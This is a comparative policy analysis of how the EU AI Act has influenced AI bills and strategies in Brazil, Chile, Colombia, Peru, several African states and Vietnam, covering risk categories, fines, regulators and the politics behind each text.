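The Chilean Senate describes its bill as inspired by the AI Act, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026). The bill also uses the Act's categories of providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Colombia's bill resembles the Act just as clearly. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* (2026) compares its three levels to a traffic light and notes that the EU uses the same logic.

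The bills follow the EU most closely in the uses they ban. All four prohibit some form of manipulation, and Brazil's, Chile's and Colombia's also ban social scoring and restrict live facial recognition in public places. Under Colombia's Bill 043, only a judge could authorise live facial recognition, and only in urgent cases such as the search for a missing person. *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*, a summary on Brownpipe's company blog, notes that Brazil goes beyond the EU by banning autonomous weapons. But Brazil's bill, like the AI Act, exempts systems used solely for national defence, so the ban may cover few weapons.

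Differences in the high-risk lists are often smaller than they look. Brazil's bill lists medical diagnosis directly, while the EU covers it through its law on medical devices. Brazil's senators caused controversy by leaving social media algorithms off their list, but the EU's list omits them too. The European Parliament had wanted to include the largest platforms' recommendation systems, but negotiators left them out of the final Act.

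The resemblance is weaker in the compliance procedures than in the lists. Brazil's bill requires documentation, testing, human oversight and an "algorithmic impact assessment" for high-risk systems, but it has no CE mark and no link to European technical standards. A company in São Paulo that met the Brazilian rules would have many of the documents it needs to sell to a customer in Lisbon, but it would still have to do the European conformity assessment.

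Fines are also much lower. Brazil's bill caps them at R$50 million per violation, about €8 million, or 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil, the formula used in the country's data protection law. The AI Act's percentages apply to worldwide turnover. Chile's maximum of 20,000 UTM, a unit that the government adjusts for inflation, was worth about €1.3 million in early December. Peru's regulation sets no fines and leaves punishment to the bodies that enforce other laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights.

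Some of the similarity also comes from the OECD. Chile, Brazil, Colombia and Peru all endorsed its AI principles in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and the Act's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's. A shared definition is therefore weak evidence of EU influence, but a shared list of banned uses is better evidence because the OECD's principles contain no such list.

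### What Brazil added

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced Bill 2338 in May 2023. A commission of jurists, chaired by a judge from one of the country's highest courts, had drafted it the year before. The EU had not yet agreed on the final text of its AI Act, so the jurists worked from a draft and added their own ideas.

The Brazilian bill's biggest addition is a set of individual rights. The AI Act gives people affected by a system little more than the right to complain and, in some cases, the right to an explanation. The Brazilian bill would give everyone the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system and protect them against discrimination by it. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it.

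By 2023, the idea of reviewing automated decisions had been part of Brazilian law for more than a decade. A 2011 act on credit histories let borrowers request such a review, and the later data protection law lets people request one for decisions that a computer made alone. In 2019 Congress tried to require that a person carry out the review, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause. Bill 2338 would partly restore it, although the Senate's wording lets companies take account of context, risk and the state of the technology. Europe is still relevant, since the 1995 Directive already had a rule on automated decisions.

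Brazil's AI bill would require AI developers to pay copyright holders, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). This requirement has no European model. EU copyright law lets commercial developers train on publicly available works unless the owner has opted out, and the AI Act adds only duties to respect those opt-outs and publish a summary of the training data. Brazil's senators responded to a domestic campaign. Artists mobilised in the second half of 2024 after the singer Marisa Monte called for clear copyright rules, according to *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil*, an analysis by the research and advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil. The bill also provides for a sandbox in which companies can negotiate directly with rights holders. The Rio Times expects heavy pressure to amend the copyright rules before any vote.

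Brazil would also spread supervision across existing regulators, with the data protection authority, the ANPD, as coordinator. Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that give new tasks to executive bodies, and Bill 2338 came from a senator, so in December 2025 the government sent Congress a companion bill to set up the network of regulators. The companion bill is Bill 6237/2025 (Baumert, 2025, *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year*). This arrangement is less original than the copyright rules, because the EU also leaves AI in banks to financial supervisors.

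Several of these regulators have stopped waiting for Congress. TozziniFreire describes three cases:

- The Federal Council of Medicine adopted rules in February 2026 that keep the final decision on diagnosis and treatment with the doctor. They forbid AI systems to communicate a diagnosis directly to a patient, and they took effect in August.
- Anatel, the telecoms regulator, has made eight principles binding on operators that use AI, including fairness, privacy and explainability.
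- The securities regulator created a financial technology division in July 2026, partly to write guidelines on advanced computing tools.

The medical rule is stricter on that point than anything in the AI Act, while Anatel's principles are so general that an operator could probably claim to follow them already. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that Brazil's electoral court also set demanding AI rules for the 2026 campaign. Brazil has some binding AI rules, but they may not cover a recruiter or a lender that uses AI.

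Domestic lobbying also led to cuts in the bill. On 28 November 2024 the Senate's rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, published a new version with weaker duties for high-risk uses. At the request of the National Confederation of Industries, he removed protections for workers, including rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. Data Privacy Brasil publicly objected to the weaker text. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December.

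### Why Brazil still has no AI law

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 10 December 2024, and it has been in the Chamber of Deputies since. A special committee there has been working on it, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. A year after the Senate vote, he had still not published his text. A coalition of civil society groups asked him to release it and allow time for analysis, according to Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025).

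Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, then agreed with Ribeiro to schedule a final opinion for 19 May 2026 and a floor vote for 27 May. Both dates passed without result. TozziniFreire blames political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that in June Motta said the text was still in preparation and that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate. The Senate has to consider any changes the Chamber makes. By July the plan was to vote after the October elections.

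The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, after the elections. On 3 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting to clear pending business and pass the 2027 budget, according to Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*. A vote on the AI bill before the new year is possible but unlikely, because the text is contested, it needs the Senate's agreement, and the December schedule is crowded.

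The Chamber can regulate technology companies. Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, reported on the same day that the Chamber had passed a bill to stop large platforms favouring their own products, which now goes to the Senate. The AI bill affects far more companies and, unlike a competition law, sets artists against developers.

### Chile's government turns away from the European model

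Gabriel Boric's government sent an EU-style AI bill to Chile's Congress in 2024, and the lower house passed a version of it. José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric as president in March 2026, and by August his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, was calling the bill "incongruente" (inconsistent) and criticising its basis in European law. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that she looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which she saw as encouraging investment and innovation.

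In October Lincolao described the replacement as a flexible text without risk categories. She wanted to allow development, testing and experimentation at every level, and warned that a country that only observes becomes a "passenger", according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). Experts consulted in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) saw the difficulty as cutting bureaucracy while still protecting people's rights.

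Other parts of the government also objected. A draft offered technology companies 100% accelerated depreciation, which would let them deduct equipment costs much sooner. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reports that the finance ministry worried about the lost revenue. The president's advisers had technical and legal doubts.

Meanwhile, the Senate's committee on science and the future grew tired of waiting and voted unanimously in November to take up the EU-inspired bill. It set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, and the government filed its substitute that day. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe the substitute as a framework law that lets companies develop and use AI without prior authorisation and leaves penalties to existing general and sector laws. Tax incentives and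 the use of copyrighted works are left for later debate, so the finance ministry seems to have got its way.

The AI Act doesn't require a licence for most high-risk systems, so allowing AI systems "without prior authorisation" is less of a break with Europe than it sounds. The difference is in what a company must do and document before it sells a system, and in whether a dedicated authority can fine it afterwards.

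The Senate could still keep the original bill or combine the two. Chilean lawmakers are willing to regulate particular harms. In July, 128 deputies voted for a separate bill against deepfakes that recognises a "right to digital integrity", according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). But a European-style AI law would need an authority to enforce it, and Boric's government had planned to use the agency that Chile's new data protection law creates. In October a Senate committee backed delaying that law by a year, to December 2027, to give companies, public bodies and the agency more time, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026).

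### Peru's rules and the lighter laws nearby

Peru passed the region's first AI law in July 2023, before the EU had finished its own. The short statute promotes AI for economic and social development and contains principles but hardly any duties. The government added European features two years later in its implementing regulation, Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, which bans some uses, classifies others as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight. The decree took effect in January 2026 and gives sectors between one and four years to comply, with health, education and finance among the earliest.

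Peru has therefore got further than Brazil with a much less ambitious text. A government can issue a decree without a legislative majority, and companies have less reason to oppose a decree that carries no fines of its own. A decree is also easier to reverse, because the next government can amend it by decree.

El Salvador chose lighter regulation from the start. Its 2025 law is meant to attract AI developers, and provides for a national agency to promote the technology and legal protection for those who build it. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has advertised light regulation as a reason for AI companies to invest there. Neither Argentina nor Uruguay had a general AI law at the end of 2025.

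### Colombia's third attempt

Two general AI bills have lapsed in Colombia in about a year. The first, Bill 442 of 2025, was inspired by the European regulation. The second, Bill 043, merged more than thirteen proposals, and three ministries supported it. President Gustavo Petro asked Congress in September 2025 to treat it as urgent. A joint working group met at least three times, and in December a senator from Petro's coalition, the Historic Pact, spoke of consensus. The bill lapsed without a vote on 19 June 2026, because Colombian law shelves any bill that Congress doesn't pass within two legislative years.

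Colombia's Historic Pact introduced Bill 025 shortly before leaving office. According to Adolfo Gómez, a lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), it repeats most of Bill 043 and adds principles on local knowledge and free competition. At least two other general AI bills are before Congress. Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, another lawyer, expects the new government of Abelardo de la Espriella not to support Bill 025 as it stands. Colombia still had no AI law in October, when Lozano (2026) asked in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia* whether this would harm the country.

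Daniel Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, thinks Colombia's bill would be the wrong law because the AI Act relies on a market of hundreds of millions of people, national authorities, technical experts and money, which Colombia can't import along with the text. He expects "regulatory mimicry", with duties that local companies and public bodies can't meet and that barely constrain the foreign companies behind the most powerful systems. He accepts the bill's purpose and doesn't object to learning from Europe.

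Arias Rivera supports this with three more specific points. Bill 025 requires impact assessments and oversight without making clear who would do the work or pay for it. A small Colombian company that uses a foreign model may not have access to the training data or safeguards it would need to assess the model. The bill also lets the Ministry of Science, as the national AI authority, update the list of high-risk uses by administrative act. He wants clearer legislative criteria and effective review for decisions that affect fundamental rights.

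The argument about capacity is the strongest, since Kenya's data protection authority and even the EU have had the same problem. Colombia could build on its Superintendency of Industry and Commerce, which has enforced a data protection law since 2012, so it is odd that the bill gives the leading role to a ministry whose main job is to promote science and technology.

Arias Rivera's objection about the small company using a foreign model is partly that Colombia might copy Europe too loosely. He praises the AI Act's division of duties between provider and deployer, and a bill that kept it would spare the small company most of the burden. Colombia would then have to enforce the provider's duties against companies in California, which is hard, though Brazil's order against Meta shows that a regulator with a large enough market can do it. The small company could also check some things without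 seeing inside the model, such as whether a recruitment tool rejects women more often than similarly qualified men.

Colombia's bill also takes its power to update the high-risk list from the EU AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can add uses to Annex III only if they meet set criteria and fall within the eight areas it already covers, and the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. Colombia's bill requires public consultation and a reasoned decision. Giving Congress a right to object would answer much of the criticism of this power without changing the rest of the bill.

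The sponsors don't appear to have replied to Arias Rivera. They could reasonably say that institutions rarely exist before the laws that need them, and that Colombia would still have no AI authority in ten years if it waited to build the capacity first. That would be a good answer if the bill came with a budget, but Bill 043 planned an expert council of unpaid members.

The journalist Camilo Andrés García told Revista Raya that the Colombian debate ignores how people there already use AI. He had investigated a Facebook page with 1,146 AI-generated videos and 384.5 million views. Fifty of them mentioned De la Espriella, all favourably, and featured reporters and witnesses who don't exist. García did not identify who runs the page or link it to the government. Facebook had labelled the videos as AI content, but some users still took them for real events. Bill 043 would have required little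 more than disclosure for AI uses outside its high-risk class, so it might have required only what Facebook was already doing.

### Do lawmakers cite trade with Europe?

Lawmakers' stated reasons for these bills are mostly about rights, harm and innovation, and none of those cited here has to do with selling AI to Europe. The explanatory note to Brazil's Bill 2338 presents it as a risk-based law that rests on rights and gives companies legal certainty. Brazilian deputies combined eight requests into one hearing on generative AI, copyright and the integrity of information, according to the Chamber of Deputies transcript. Colombia's sponsors say they want ethical and responsible AI. Chile's senators say the duties attached to a system should grow with the harm it can do.

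Constitutional tradition is at least as plausible an explanation for these bills as EU influence. Brazil's constitution has long included habeas data, and Chile amended its own in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Arias Rivera himself draws on this tradition to criticize the Colombian bill, citing judgments of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights to argue that a state must create the conditions for a right and not merely declare it.

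Trade figures offer a check on politicians' stated reasons, which aren't always their real ones. The EU accounts for about a sixth of Brazil's goods trade and somewhat more than a tenth of Chile's, Colombia's and Peru's. Those shares are too similar to explain why one country has a detailed bill, another a decree and a third a government that wants neither. Goods trade is also a crude measure of EU exposure in AI, because these countries mostly sell Europe soy, copper, coffee, fuel and fruit. Figures for software and data services would be more useful.

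Chile offers a better test because its position on AI rules changed with its president while its trade stayed much the same. A new trade agreement with the EU took effect in February 2025, but eighteen months later the government rejected the European model for AI. *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that Lincolao took the debate to Washington in September 2026, on a trip that included the White House.

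Exporters haven't behaved as the market access explanation predicts either. Brazil's industry confederation asked the Senate to weaken EU-style rules rather than lobbying for them. And if having data protection rules similar to the EU's led countries to copy the AI Act, Argentina and Uruguay should have copied it first, since the EU has recognized their data protection as adequate for more than a decade.

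Emulation explains the pattern better than market access does. Brazilian jurists, Chilean officials and Colombian ministries all needed a structure for a difficult law, and the EU had the most complete one available. Emulation also helps explain why the bills borrow the parts that are easiest to copy, such as the risk levels and the bans, while fines and regulators come from national law. Market access may still matter to individual companies. Brazil's adequacy decision of January 2026 also gives its government a reason to keep data protection close to the EU's, but no comparable reason for the Chamber of Deputies to hurry with Bill 2338.

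## How far has the EU shaped AI policy in Africa?

Brazil, Chile and Colombia are arguing over AI bills, but most African governments are at an earlier stage, and many have no national AI policy. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 of the 55 African Union (AU) members as having adopted a national AI strategy by April 2026. The total depends on what counts as adoption. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) treats Algeria's strategy as a draft but counts a Moroccan roadmap that the OECD leaves out. Gabon was finalising a strategy in late November, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026). On any of these counts, about a third of African states have a strategy.

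Surveys of the more active governments can make the share look larger. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored 20 countries on a twelve-point scale and found that over half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had added budgets, laws or monitoring.

The national AI strategies are mostly plans for economic development. Kenya plans data centres and more than 100,000 km of optic fibre by 2027, according to *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026). Nigeria aims to give 70% of its young workers basic AI skills. Some governments have added ethical principles. Zimbabwe's cabinet, for example, approved a charter in November 2026 to guide the country's strategy. None of the six countries compared below is known to have passed a general AI law.

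### The African Union's strategy

The AU's Executive Council, made up of member states' ministers, endorsed a non-binding Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. The AU asks its members to write national strategies in line with it, and to pass or amend laws on related matters such as data protection, intellectual property and cybersecurity. It also proposes a regional ethics board and common ethics guidelines. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, find it unclear whether the AU expects members to pass AI laws as well.

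The AU had another purpose for its AI strategy. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the AU Commission, told ministers that it would be one of the "advocacy instruments" for Africa's common position in UN negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. AU ministers had asked for a working group on AI in 2019, but Yilma and Wodajo think that most of the final text came from hurried work between April and July 2024.

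The strategy's treatment of risk differs from the EU's. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe four categories:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies;
- system-level risks, such as bias and the misuse of personal data;
- structural risks, such as unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI;
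- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

The AU's categories describe kinds of harm, whereas the AI Act ranks uses by how dangerous they are. A regulator can look up recruitment in the Act's Annex III and see what a provider has to do. The AU's "structural risk" category covers unemployment, which the Act hardly addresses, but imposes no duties on anyone.

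The EU serves as a model for African lawmakers. The African Union (AU) lists the EU AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and British AI regulation as examples of best practice. Of the three, only the EU had enacted a general AI law that other governments could work from. Yilma and Wodajo expect AU members to use it, because most based their data protection laws on European texts rather than on the AU's own Malabo Convention, which they were slow to ratify.

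Okolo and Raji call the strategy African-centred, while Yilma and Wodajo think it mostly follows concepts from Western organisations. Yilma and Wodajo point to a March 2024 meeting where the OECD brought together AU officials and the strategy's drafters, partly to share practices that could inform the text. The four categories support Okolo and Raji's view, but the proposed ethics boards and guidelines are much like those that the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, recommend to everybody.

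### Kenya's bill

Kenya has come closest to a European-style AI law, with a bill that Senator Karen Nyamu brought to the Senate in February 2026 (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, 2026). An earlier bill, from 2023, drew much less on European rules. It would have set up a professional society for robotics and AI and introduced licences, and critics called it narrow and hard to enforce.

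Like the AI Act, Nyamu's bill distinguishes providers from deployers, sets risk levels, and provides for regulatory sandboxes and a public register of high-risk systems. The law firm Oraro & Company notes in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* that the bill's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal purposes, as the EU's does. The bill's terms "conformity audits" and "post-market surveillance" are good evidence of borrowing because they come from product safety law.

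The details differ more than the vocabulary:

| | Kenya's bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned systems | Those that a new AI commissioner classes as a severe threat | Nine practices listed in the law |
| High-risk systems | Systems in critical sectors, such as health, finance and agriculture | Specific listed uses, and safety parts of regulated products |
| Checks before use | Risk and human rights assessments by providers and deployers | Conformity assessment by the provider; rights assessment by some deployers |
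| Jobs | Workforce impact assessments and retraining where AI affects employment | No such duty |
| Maximum penalty | KSh 5 million (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover; no prison terms |

Other local provisions require consent for the use of a person's face or voice and give Kenya's county governments a part in overseeing AI. Directors and officers could go to prison if they knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence. The penalties would therefore fall unevenly. A fine of KSh 5 million would matter little to a large American company whose directors live in California, but the founder of a Nairobi start-up would have to take the threat of prison seriously.

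The Kenyan Senate's technology committee rejected the AI bill in October. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that the committee feared the mix of fines, criminal liability and compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. By December, the committee was recommending that the Senate shelve the bill until Kenya has a national AI policy, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. The government had released a draft of that policy for public comment by July.

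Kenya added the prison terms itself, so the committee was partly rejecting features that didn't come from Europe. Some critics also object to the features that did. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* treats the four risk levels as a burden on a new industry. Senators could address that objection by limiting the high-risk category to particular uses, which would bring the bill closer to the AI Act.

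### Ethiopia, Morocco and Angola

Ethiopia's draft follows the AI Act's approach too. Yilma and Wodajo report that the draft ranks AI by risk, bans certain systems and adds criminal penalties. The government had prepared for the draft in its 2024 AI policy, which it described as a foundation for later legislation.

The Ethiopian AI Institute, a state body, is drafting the law and would gain powers under it. A 2022 regulation already lets the institute carry out research, develop and sell AI products, write AI policy, help the police with AI-related crime, and regulate private research. The institute would therefore supervise companies it may also compete with. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, and Ethiopia would benefit from adopting the same requirement.

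The government had put the draft forward by June 2026, but there is no sign that it has become law. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Ethiopia's emerging AI in criminal justice regulation* describes the rules for AI in criminal proceedings as based on the 2024 policy and on binding law in areas such as data protection.

Less is known about Morocco's bill. Yilma and Wodajo report that it would create a regulatory agency and that the government proposed the bill before adopting an AI strategy. A new agency is weak evidence of European influence, since almost any AI law would need one. In mid-2026 Morocco was still only considering legislation.

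European influence is clearer in Angola. Tech Hive Advisory's *Review of Angola's Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence* finds that the structure of the country's AI bill is "heavily influenced" by the OECD's principles and the EU's risk-based approach. The bill also reflects Angola's own aims of building a domestic AI industry and securing technological sovereignty.

### Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt

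Nigeria's parliament has several AI bills before it. One would set up a national AI commission, another a regulatory authority, and a third a general framework for developing and using AI. Okolo and Raji examined a 2023 bill, since merged with others by the House of Representatives, that lists ethical principles such as fairness and transparency and requires risk assessments but doesn't sort AI systems into levels of risk. The national strategy, published in September 2025, cites UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit.

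Nigeria's binding rules on AI come from data protection law. Under the 2023 data protection act, people can refuse to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR gives nearly the same rights, so European law already shapes how a Nigerian lender may use an algorithm. Since September 2025, organisations must also test AI tools in low-risk settings, monitor them and stop using them if they can't control the risks.

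The Central Bank of Nigeria has gone further than the EU in regulating AI used to detect money laundering and fraud. In 2025 it told financial institutions to automate their checks for both by March 2028, and to have independent experts validate the AI models every year for accuracy, fairness and bias. As Okoro and Radeljić point out, the EU's AI Act doesn't automatically treat such checks as high-risk.

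Two other Nigerian bills propose rules with no counterpart in the AI Act. They would make companies that handle Nigerians' data keep a local office, store the data in Nigeria and, above a certain revenue, pay a levy. Their sponsors want more control over foreign companies, which the AI Act would do little to provide.

South Africa published a draft national AI policy in 2026 but withdrew it in April. *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the country is therefore missing from the World Bank's map of economies with an AI strategy. In December it still had only a policy framework from 2024. Companies are going ahead without a national policy. Altron, a South African technology group, announced in October 2025 that it had opened the country's first "AI factory", a computing centre built on NVIDIA equipment (JURIST, *AI Sovereignty in South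 Africa*, 2026).

Egypt has the longest record of the three. It adopted its first AI strategy around 2020 and updated it in 2025, and it has a charter for responsible AI and a national governance framework. A study by Ogoh, Eke and Stahl, summarised by Yilma and Wodajo, found that the AI policies of six North African countries, including Egypt, were increasingly aligned with those of Europe and North America. That alignment is in non-binding commitments. Egypt has been considering an AI law, but it hasn't written the EU's duties into its own law.

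### Who helps to write the texts?

Foreign involvement is most visible in AI strategies. Germany's development agency, GIZ, and The Future Society, a think tank, supported the drafting of Rwanda's and Ghana's strategies. CoinGeek's *African countries bracing for AI adoption amid glaring challenges* cites a report according to which international organisations "can be influential" in such work, with Rwanda and Senegal as examples. It also notes that UNESCO was giving guidance to several governments. In Gabon, development partners reviewed the draft strategy with officials.

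Foreign advisers' involvement in the bills is harder to see. Kenya's bill came from a single senator and Ethiopia's from a government institute. Advisers may still have commented on either text, but governments seldom publish such advice.

Not all donors want African countries to copy the AI Act. In March 2026 the OECD, the French development agency and Britain's foreign ministry organised a workshop in Nairobi for officials and experts from 12 African countries. In its conclusions, the OECD favours a risk-based approach but advises governments to look first at what their data protection, consumer and sector laws already cover. Where regulators have limited capacity, enforcing existing law better may achieve more than setting up a new institution. This advice supports the decision by Kenya's Senate committee to wait.

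A large country such as Nigeria can choose among many partners. It has signed a statement on AI and data flows with the United States, a trade partnership with Britain that covers AI governance, and an agreement on digitalisation and AI with Denmark that includes €12 million of investment. It began negotiating a science and technology agreement with the European Commission only in February 2026.

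### Will the European model work in Africa?

Kinfe Yilma of the University of Leeds and Grace Mutung'u of Strathmore University in Nairobi argued in June 2026 that the EU's approach to AI legislation won't work in Africa. Their article, reprinted by Stuff as *AI regulation in Africa* (2026), accepts that Africa needs AI legislation and that the EU's approach isn't bad in itself, but raises two objections to adopting it there.

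African states already have digital laws that they don't enforce. Many passed data protection acts without setting up an authority to enforce them, as Egypt did at first, or set one up without enough money. An AI law would probably go unenforced too.

The second objection, made by Yilma and Mutung'u, is that European law assumes mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and people who know their rights. Most African countries have weak institutions, informal flows of data and many people who can't easily exercise their legal rights. Yilma and Mutung'u would rather lawmakers began with what AI is doing in Africa and asked, for example, who benefits when governments use AI in policing or social protection, who controls African users' data, and who protects speakers of languages that content moderation systems handle badly.

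The two objections need different remedies. If the problem is that nobody enforces the law, a locally designed law would fail just as easily as a European one. Yilma and Mutung'u suggest that enforcement is "perhaps" weak because the laws fit poorly, but lack of money explains much of the weakness, wherever the law came from. Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska studied Worldcoin, a company that scanned people's eyes in Kenya to create digital identities, and found several breaches of Kenya's data protection act. The copied law covered the case well enough, but enforcement was weak, especially in getting data deleted.

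Until governments have better laws, Yilma and Mutung'u want them to consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive areas such as health care. The regulators Yilma and Mutung'u worry about would find this difficult, since it would mean finding out which hospitals use AI and deciding which systems are high-risk. That is a large part of the work an AI Act requires. A moratorium could also stop tools like those Ethiopia and Rwanda have used to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer. Patients at clinics with no specialist to read the images might be worse off.

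Supporters of the European model reasonably reply that a small regulator that borrows the AI Act doesn't have to write its own definitions or list of dangerous uses. It can also draw on a growing body of official guidance and, eventually, court decisions. Companies that already follow the Act for European customers would have less to learn at home. If several African countries borrowed the same text, a start-up in Accra could expand to Nairobi without redoing its paperwork.

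Kenya's bill would have brought few of these advantages, because it left out the most useful part of the EU's law, the list of high-risk uses. That list lets a company work out for itself whether it is covered. In Kenya, companies would have had to wait for the commissioner to classify systems across whole sectors, including agriculture. A crop advice app might have landed in the same class as a tool that decides who gets a loan. A regulator with few staff needs either a law closer to the EU's or a much shorter one.

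The trade argument is weaker, because the AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision to reward Kenya for copying it. Common rules within Africa could be worth more, but countries won't arrive at them by borrowing separately, as the data protection laws of Zambia and Zimbabwe showed. The African Continental Free Trade Area's protocol on digital trade, which Nigeria ratified in November 2025, would be a better starting point. It commits its parties to frameworks for the safe and responsible use of new technologies, but leaves them to work out what that means.

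### Does market access explain the pattern?

If governments copied the AI Act to protect sales to Europe, the countries that sell Europe the most digital services should have the rules most similar to it. The exposure column below is a rough judgement based on each country's industries, not on measured exports, so only large differences between countries are meaningful.

| Country | Digital business with the EU | Resemblance to the AI Act |
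|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Large: call centres and IT services, mainly for French-speaking clients | Unclear: a bill with a new regulator |
| Egypt | Large: outsourcing and technology services | Weak: a strategy, a charter and a governance framework |
| South Africa | Considerable: banks and multinational groups | Weak: a 2024 framework; draft policy withdrawn |
| Nigeria | Moderate: fintechs that sell across borders | Weak: ethical principles and several competing bills |
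| Kenya | Moderate: fintech, data labelling and support work | Strong in outline, but the bill has stalled |
| Ethiopia | Small | Strong: risk levels and bans |

The pattern is almost the opposite of the prediction that countries more exposed to EU markets will copy the AI Act more closely. Ethiopia has the least to lose in Europe but one of the closest copies, while Egypt and South Africa have much more at stake and no comparable bill. Angola, which depends mainly on oil, does not fit the prediction either. Six countries are too few to rule out market pressure, and Morocco, the most exposed of them, would fit the prediction if its final text follows the AI Act closely.

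The stated motives don't suggest market pressure either. In its summary, the Parliament of Kenya justifies the bill by citing worries about the originality of academic and creative work, lost jobs and children's use of AI. One of the bill's aims is to align Kenya with international AI standards, which could have a commercial purpose, but the summary doesn't mention exports. According to Ngugi, Kenya's AI sector consists largely of start-ups that adapt open-source tools for local problems in farming, health care, lending and education. Most of these firms have no European customers, so a European-style law would cost them money without opening a market.

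Donor influence explains African countries' AI strategies better than their AI bills. If European donors were spreading the AI Act, its influence should be clearest where they helped with drafting. Rwanda had German support, but it has so far issued a policy and ethics guidelines, which are closer to UNESCO's recommendations than to EU product law. Donors seem to affect whether a small country has a strategy, and they may have made European ideas more familiar to the officials who later write laws.

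Emulation is the best explanation for the bills in Ethiopia, Kenya and Angola, as it is for those in Latin America. It also explains why Kenya's senators could drop their bill so easily. They faced objections about the cost to local developers and did not have to weigh these against the loss of a European market.

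## How far has the EU shaped AI policy in Southeast Asia?

Vietnam has turned a bill with clear European features into law, which Brazil, Colombia and Kenya have not done. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence (134/2025/QH15) took effect on 1 March 2026. It was the first comprehensive AI law in force in Southeast Asia, according to *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026). Most other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have relied on voluntary guidelines, as Singapore, the region's richest country, has since 2019.

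### How Vietnam's draft became less European

Vietnam wrote its AI law in about three months. The government ordered it in late August 2025. The Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft in late September and took comments until 20 October (Nguyen and Do, *Vietnam's draft AI Law*, 2025). The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December, with 429 of 434 deputies in favour (Viet Nam News, *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The assembly passed 34 laws that day, according to MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance*. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that companies had too little time to analyse the text.

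The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia finds in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* that Vietnam's law takes many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act. The drafts had borrowed more. The table compares them with the final text, which the government's news portal, VGP, published in English as *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The sources for the drafts are the October text itself, the National Assembly's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), and two reports, Digital Watch's *Vietnam unveils draft AI law inspired by EU model* and VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*.

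| | Drafts of autumn 2025 | Law of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Unacceptable, high, medium, low | High, medium, low, with a separate list of prohibited acts |
| General-purpose models | Transparency, safety and copyright duties for powerful ones | No specific duties |
| Supervisor | A national AI commission | The government, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Fines | Up to 2% of revenue in severe cases | Left to later government rules |
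| Reach | AI activities in Vietnam or affecting users there | AI activities in Vietnam |

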